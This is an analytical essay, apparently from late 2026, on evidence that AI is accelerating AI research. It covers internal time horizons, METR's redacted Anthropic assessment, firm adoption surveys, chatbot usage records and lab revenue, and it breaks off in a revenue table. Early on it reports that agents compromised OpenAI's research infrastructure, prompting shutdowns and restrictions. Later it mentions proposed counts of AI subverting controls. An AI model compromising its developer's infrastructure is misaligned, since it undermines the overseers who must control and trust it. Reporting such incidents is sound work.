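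A limit on computing power would explain the gap between code and experiments if it restricts how many experiments researchers can run. Security measures may also have held experiments back. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. In August it restricted Astra, its most capable class of models, and the computing power allocated to Astra in the training work it tracked fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A flat number of experiments in this period is therefore weak evidence that agents don't help with research.

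The measure closest to an outcome is OpenAI's capability score, OpenAI ECI. It is named after Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. If agents help researchers build better models sooner, such a score should start to rise faster. But more computing power would have the same effect, and the score has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks.

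### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google published comparable data from its internal use of AI. Naam combined these data with OpenAI's to quantify the gap between real research work and extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one measured inside Google.

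The longer horizons in this comparison are estimated from models' ECI scores, based on the past relationship between ECI scores and METR horizons, and were not measured by METR. For the ratios of 33 and 41, Naam used estimates for the models that the companies' data describe. The leading model as of September 1 has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

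Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal figures, the matched models have estimated horizons between six and seven hours.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Suppose the tasks in its two time ranges typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and that success falls with length along the kind of curve METR uses. The curve that passes through both rates gives these horizons:

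| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's 12 minutes is therefore plausible. A large gap remains even in this check, which doesn't use ECI. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours for the best public model, about 12 times the October figure.

Naam also argues that the internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. In the rough check, the 80% horizon hardly grew, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. This argument for slow progress is not strong, because it mostly disappears at 50%. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they depend on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

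Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong score to convert into time horizons. A small error in the conversion grows quickly for models beyond the range that METR can measure well. Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher on ECI than the last model with a reliable horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3 points, the new model's horizon is 32 times as long, but if it doubles every 4 points, the new horizon is only about 13 times as long. An error of that size would matter, but it would explain only a factor of 2.4.

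Another objection is that Anthropic may be ahead, so its models have the long horizons while OpenAI's and Google's don't. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The objection has some force against the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the leading model with the models OpenAI and Google were using, but much less against 33 and 41, because those ratios compare like with like.

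The objection that some delegated tasks are impossible is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to make an unworkable idea work. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of its tasks are impossible at every length, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to 5 minutes. If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon is under a minute, about 1/32 of its original length, and at 20% the model has no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon only falls from 120 minutes to 69 when 19% of tasks are impossible.

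A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore produce nearly all of the 33-fold gap. The share isn't public, and it may be much lower than 19%. But an 80% horizon is easily distorted when nobody has first checked that the tasks are possible.

The human times may also explain part of the gap. METR's times are for people new to a project. If the estimates for OpenAI's tasks assume a researcher who knows the code, work that takes that researcher 12 minutes could take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours, based on the ratios from METR's own code. A horizon of six or seven hours would then be roughly two to seven times as long.

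Naam is right that agents often fail at ordinary research work when left alone, and that result doesn't depend on ECI. But the internal data don't show that the models are 33 times less capable than METR's tests suggest, because the two time horizons differ in whose time they measure, which tasks they include and whether every task can be done.

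## METR's assessment of AI research speed at Anthropic

OpenAI and Google chose which of their internal figures to publish. Anthropic gave METR internal access, but controlled how much of the evidence METR could publish. On November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

### What METR examined and concluded

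METR wanted to know how much AI is accelerating research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, meaning the work of making its next models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

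The data included scores for unreleased models. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try those models itself. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

Most of the METR team thought it likely that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were now getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Doubling the rate means that models improve about as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate. It doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable or that each researcher gets twice as much done.

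METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which matches 2^0.8. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

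The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Someone who counted only the factor of 1.7 due to AI might say that it hasn't.

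In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

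### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

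Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. There is some reason to think METR would have said something different if the evidence had pointed the other way, which makes its word more credible. It had publicly criticized an earlier Anthropic report in May, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming its own view.

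However, METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

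### The capability index

The main published evidence is a chart of models' scores over time on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds the company's private tests. The line is straight if models gain points at a constant rate and steepens if they gain them faster. Steepening suggests faster progress if a point represents the same amount of improvement throughout.

METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. An index like this depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, much as METR's time-horizon chart depends on an assumed relationship between difficulty and human time. If the hardest tasks are spaced too far apart on the scale, recent gains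 will look too large.

Other reasonable assumptions gave speed-ups ranging from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled, and METR's conclusion also depends on evidence that readers can't see.

The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another problem is that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to saturation.

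### Faster progress or a single jump

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview, and considers whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and larger models tend to score higher.

A one-time boost can look like a faster trend. Suppose models normally gain 15 points a year, and halfway through one year a switch to larger models adds another 10 points at once. If models are spread evenly over that year, a straight line fitted to their scores rises by about 30 points. The rate of progress seems to have doubled, but the next year models gain 15 points again.

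How quickly scores rise after the jump distinguishes these cases. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Adding the most recent of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

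The data may contain both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commentator redrew METR's chart and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to put Mythos Preview to use raised this to 1.69. The commentator guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate.

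METR's finding about training compute seems to count against a jump, since a larger model normally takes more compute to train. But dprkay suggests METR may have meant only that compute wasn't growing faster than before, which wouldn't rule out a single large step.

On dprkay's chart, the recent Opus models gain about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. If both trends continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on the output of Mythos. That would be another temporary boost, and counting it as part of a lasting trend would exaggerate the acceleration.

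A jump plus a moderate acceleration seems the best reading of the published chart. That reading is compatible with METR's central estimate, but the chart would look much the same if the lasting speed-up were closer to 1.6x than 2x.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more research

Anthropic's own figures seem to show far larger changes. Infobae reported in October that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

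The first figure measures the share of code that AI wrote, which doesn't show how much the AI helped. If an engineer spends a day working out what to build and then has Claude write it, all of the code is AI-written, but the engineer may have saved only an hour.

The second figure measures quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times its 2021–2024 level, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If the figure measured research speed, a rise from 8 to 45 times in one quarter would be extraordinary, even allowing for the different starting periods. Nothing on the AECI chart suggests that progress sped up by close to that factor.

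Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who wrote its list of time-horizon limitations, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implied. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else the researcher does, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If β is one half and N stays the same, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8 (about 2.8) times as productive.

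Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so code output can only have risen eightfold if AI made coding enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved more time into coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

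That stability is a coincidence specific to the number 8, since putting a 45-fold rise into the same model gives a range of about 3.7 to 12. The newer figure is more striking but less informative about how productive Anthropic's researchers are.

Kwa also assumes that new code is as useful as old code, which is doubtful because AI may write more lines to do the same thing. If it wrote 1.83 times as many, a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold, and a version of the model that treats routine and important code separately gives a gain of about 2.

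People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include making a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Such code has some value, but less than the code people would have written by hand. Kwa estimates an overall gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this estimate.

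### The 26% figure

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of its R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy.

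"Led" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work measured, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

This measure is closer to research than lines of code are, but the ratings come from the same family of models that they assess. An AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed far too much work by newer models, and Claude could similarly credit itself with leading too many tasks.

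The threshold can also exaggerate change. If Claude did 45% of the work on many kinds of task in February and 55% in August, all of them could move from "collaborated" to "led" after a modest improvement. The share of work Claude does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and save little time if those tasks were quick or people had to check the results carefully.

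### Staff surveys

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating R&D. Part of its evidence was a survey asking employees how much AI helps them. In May, METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate.

METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR argued that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

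METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on material that the public couldn't see, including the survey itself and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

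Later surveys gave higher numbers. In March, Anthropic staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this could mean Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

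By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the average speed-up from Anthropic's best internal model at about 12x. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### How bottlenecks limit the speed-up

Even if AI makes some research work ten times faster, the whole may speed up much less. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 60 hours of it ten times faster but leaves the other 40 unchanged. The first part now takes 6 hours and the project takes 46, so it goes 100/46, or about 2.2, times as fast. In general:

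overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Even if the 60 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 40 hours, so the speed-up could not exceed 2.5 times. For a researcher's work as a whole to go 12 times faster, as the Slack polls suggest, AI could leave no more than about 8% of it at its original speed.

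The formula assumes that people do the same work as before. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now try far more ideas. If the extra experiments are useful, the gain is larger than the formula implies.

But those experiments need computing power, so progress can slow even when labor is plentiful. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rough rule that the overall speed of R&D is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double that speed.

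Cotra calculates a much higher number. Better algorithms and more training compute both improve models. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

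Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, finding them 2 to 3 times faster requires the square of that gain in labor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cotra notes that this is close to the factor of 12 from the Slack polls. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because the polls are so unreliable and Greenblatt's rule gives a factor of only 3.5 for the same doubling. METR's result is weak evidence of how much faster individual researchers work until someone settles how much compute matters.

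*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that a doubling driven by labor rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, but that compute could still become a limit later. Outsiders cannot easily judge how likely that is because Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

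### What companies could report

Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company has, how it distributes its computing power, and how much of its R&D spending goes to capital rather than labor. It also suggests trials that compare people with AI, reviews of how many AI errors went unnoticed, and counts of incidents in which AI systems subverted their instructions or controls.

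Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful for judging a speed-up. They would show how much work AI has left unchanged (the 40 hours in the example above) and whether researchers are moving toward or away from coding, which is an input to Kwa's model. Headcount and compute data would help separate the effect of AI from the effects of hiring and new hardware.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive measures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would partly address Anthropic's concern about helping competitors, but industry-wide totals would hide an acceleration at a single company.

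In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own risk staff's. But during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

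## Surveys of firms and records of chatbot use

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models. Across the US economy, 25.0% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Such adoption figures are easy to misread, and published US estimates for late 2025 alone range from 18% to 78%.

### The Census Bureau's question

The 25.0% figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which Allen (2026) describes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census Bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into groups of 200,000. It surveys a different group every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions every 12 weeks. About 20,000 firms answered each of the last surveys of 2025.

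From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), and by September 2025 about 10% did. The think tank EIG points out that a firm could use AI to write marketing material or organize its accounts and still correctly answer no. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". In the first survey with the new wording, 17.3% said yes.

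Very little of that jump was real growth. By Allen's figures, the rate under the old wording had risen 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. Two more months at that pace would have added less than one point, so the new wording accounts for more than six of the seven points.

The change also altered comparisons between industries. Adoption went from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms now seemed less than three times as likely as manufacturers to use AI, down from nearly five times.

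The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that several early papers took low US rates as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms. The bank's economists think the rates were low mostly because the survey question asked only about use in production. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying that ratio to the US rate from early 2025 gives an estimate of 34%, twice the rate found with the new question. The European survey asks about eight AI technologies by name, which may remind people of uses that a single general question misses.

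Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the new wording but reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed it because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023. The change does make it hard to tell whether adoption has sped up. A table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the national rate rising from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months, ending in early October 2026. That rise of 7.3 points is larger than the 3.9 points in the last year of the old series, but the relative increase is smaller, at 42% compared with 68%. Rewording the question had changed the rate by about as much as those eleven months of growth did.

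The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name has had no visible effect. An effect of about a point would be hard to see, since the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 and then recovered.

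### The reported retreat of large firms

In September 2025, Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data showing that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from a peak of around 14% in July to about 12%. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* also reported the dip but questioned the wording of the survey question.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart with another year of data. Under the new wording, the share of these large firms using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% by early October, the highest rate of any size group.

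Large firms clearly didn't give up on AI, but it is harder to tell whether they paused in the summer of 2025, because the old series ended before it could show any recovery. Chance may explain part of the dip. Only 2.2% of the survey's responses, or about 440 per survey, come from firms of this size, so a single reading of 12% could easily be off by three points in either direction. Apollo's chart averaged six surveys, which makes large errors less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

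Even a real decline would not have meant that AI was getting worse. GPT-5, released that August, had a longer time horizon than any model METR had tested before.

### Why surveys disagree

Allen compares the Census survey with two others from the end of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals about their own use of generative AI. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks executives about their firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) provides another figure, which weights the Census answers by each firm's number of employees.

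| What the estimate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees (Bonney and colleagues) | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Firms that use language models, weighted by employees (executives) | 54% |
| Firms that use any AI, weighted by employees (executives) | 78% |

All of these figures could be roughly right. For example, an economy might have one firm of 910 people and nine firms of ten people each. If only the large firm uses AI, and 400 of its staff use it themselves, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

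The US economy is nearly as lopsided. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide 27% of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Since large firms use AI more, weighting firms by their number of employees raises the measured rate of AI use.

But weighting raised the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which leaves most of the gap to 78% unexplained. Allen suggests some firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use. About a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives are probably better informed, but they may feel pressure to report that they are using AI to become more efficient.

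Employees who use AI without telling their employer would raise the worker figure but not the firm figures. Early surveys found a fair amount of such use. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the gap, because executives now report higher rates than workers do.

The period a survey asks about can also affect its results. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 Census survey of households in which 57% of adults said that someone at home had used AI in the past two months. A single use by one member of the household would count. For workers, the period matters less than the frequency. About 41% used generative AI for work at all and 35% had used it in the past week, but only 12% had used it every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69% of firms actively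 use AI but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for companies, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives Ramp's rate for September 2026 as 55.9%, when the Census rate was about 24%. Ramp misses firms that use only free chatbots, which should lower its figure. Its rate is probably higher because of who its customers are. They lean toward the technology industry and exclude large enterprises that manage their spending with other providers, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) introduces the figure as more than half of "all businesses", but it applies only to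 Ramp's customers.

Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly uses AI. More than a third of the respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the result is weak evidence about a typical firm.

Estimates of how fast AI is spreading should come from a single series whose question and sample have not changed.

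### How Anthropic classifies conversations

A survey can show that a law firm uses AI, but usually not what the firm uses it for. AI companies have records of what their users ask. The best-known public analysis of such records is the Anthropic Economic Index, last updated on June 26, 2026.

Anthropic samples conversations from its apps and from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The Decoder reports that the sample from February 2026 contained a million conversations. Anthropic used to sample a single week for each edition, but it now samples a small share of conversations every day.

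Claude then answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymized transcript. It matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. If someone pastes in a program that keeps crashing, the match would be "modifying software to correct errors". That was the most common task in November 2025, at 6% of conversations in the Claude.ai app and 10% of API records. The match shows which occupation normally does such work, not the user's own occupation, so a teacher repairing a hobby website would count toward programming.

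Other questions cover whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, how long a person would need for the task without AI, whether Claude succeeded, and how much autonomy Claude had. Anthropic also uses the estimate of human time to calculate time saved, as in its claim that AI cut task times by 80%, but nobody timed the users on the same work without AI.

Anthropic also sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user learns from Claude or works on the task with it. The most hands-off conversations, in which the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% of Claude.ai use in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% by November. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Anthropic's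 models improved during those months, so declining capability can't explain the drop.

The June edition by Anthropic (2026) rates Claude's autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because they leave Claude little to decide, while building a website or a game scores high. Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. For blog posts and articles, the typical chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

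Claude Code users are more likely to choose Anthropic's stronger models, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Among conversations that used the mid-sized Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Average autonomy could therefore rise just because people switched to Claude Code. Part of the remaining gap may reflect who uses each product, since someone who wants to hand over a whole job will probably choose Claude Code.

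### Success on longer tasks

Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, as it does in METR's tests. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic says that time horizons measured from usage might differ from those in a study with a consistent set of tasks, in a statement reproduced in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026).

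One reason is that users choose what to attempt. Suppose Claude could complete 15 out of 100 eight-hour jobs, and users try it only on the 20 that look most promising. If ten of the 15 feasible jobs are among those 20, the success rate in the records will be 50%. METR's agents have to attempt every task, so they would score 15%.

Users can also break up a long job and correct mistakes along the way. An analyst who needs a market report might ask for an outline, fix it, and then request one section at a time. The records could show a successful eight-hour task, even though Claude never worked for more than a few minutes without correction.

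The success ratings come from Claude itself, based only on the transcript. If a user copies some code and leaves, the transcript doesn't show whether the code worked.

Success rates can also rise because people get better at using the model. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. An influx of beginners could lower the average success rate even as the model improved.

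### What ChatGPT users do differently

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, used language models to classify messages from consumer accounts. About 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Programming made up about 4% of messages, while computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 34% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025.

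The low share of coding in ChatGPT use reflects the product's huge general audience, not an inability to write code. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) put that audience at more than 800 million people a week. Claude attracted relatively more programmers. Each company's records cover only the people who chose its products, so they can't be used to judge what AI in general is good at.

The share of ChatGPT messages that were about work fell over that year, but the number of work messages more than tripled. The share fell because non-work use grew even faster.

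### From usage to capability

Adoption can rise while models stay the same. A small firm might subscribe after a price cut, or its accounting software might add an AI feature in an update. Capability can also rise without affecting adoption, because firms that use AI are already counted as adopters.

Firms' forecasts suggest that adoption doesn't closely follow the latest models. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expected AI use with what the Census survey later found. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Models improved a lot in between, yet the forecast was close, so firms' AI use probably depended more on their own plans than on what new models could do. Their forecasts in 2023 had been too high, though, so the close match may partly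 be luck.

Records of chatbot use mostly contain tasks that people already expect chatbots to be able to do, so a new ability won't appear in them until users discover it. For example, a model might be able to prepare a company's tax return months before anyone trusts it to try.

Longer delegated tasks and fewer human corrections are better evidence of model improvement than rising adoption, which has many possible explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seven-point rise in the Census rate had an 80% chance if models improved quickly over the past year and a 60% chance if they didn't improve at all. Seeing that rise should move someone from even odds to only 57% in favor of fast improvement. Now suppose that the same people, using the same product, began to hand over tasks twice as long without needing to correct the results more often. A better model is the most obvious explanation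 for that change. If it had a 60% chance with fast improvement and a 10% chance with none, seeing it should move someone from even odds to 86%.

Fewer corrections are a good sign only if people still check the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. With that much to read, people may correct less because they read less of it. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Changes in staff therefore can't explain the increase, but employees may have adopted the tools just when their workload grew.

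*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use, like their card spending, stays steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. Stevens concludes that people still direct most AI use. The pattern is good evidence against large numbers of agents working around the clock, but weaker evidence about how much an agent can do alone. An agent that answers a bank's customers will do little on Sunday if few customers contact the bank, and an engineer who gives an agent a six-hour job every Tuesday morning adds nothing to weekend use.

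AI companies could publish much better evidence from the records they already have. For example, Anthropic could report how many rounds of back-and-forth the same group of users needs to write a blog post in its chat app before and after it releases a new model. If the number fell from 13 to 6, and users didn't later have to rewrite more of the posts, that would be strong evidence that the new model was more capable.

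## The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Revenue data reflect how much customers pay for AI, unlike adoption surveys. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to about $131 billion at the end of October 2026.

### Revenue as a benchmark

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue a favorite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model on questions like those in a test, but customers are unlikely to keep paying for a model that does well only on the test. Customers also pay for work that no test includes. Todd accepts that price can differ from value, but expects competition from open-source models to push prices below value more often than above it.

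One weakness of this argument is that people pay for what they believe is useful, which may not be what is useful. Many programmers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI even though it had slowed them down. A business could make the same mistake, though it has more reason to check when it is spending millions.

Todd's revenue series covers the leading AI companies except Google, whose Gemini revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. The total grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. The combined growth rate rises as the faster-growing firm becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither firm speeds up. For example, suppose one firm starts with revenue of $10 billion and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows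 tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6 times in the first year, 4.75 in the second and 6.7 in the third.

Todd therefore asked what would happen once Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI and had less market share left to win. The Next Web reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, at $30 billion. The table extends the series to October.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth since previous date, as a yearly rate |
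|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | |
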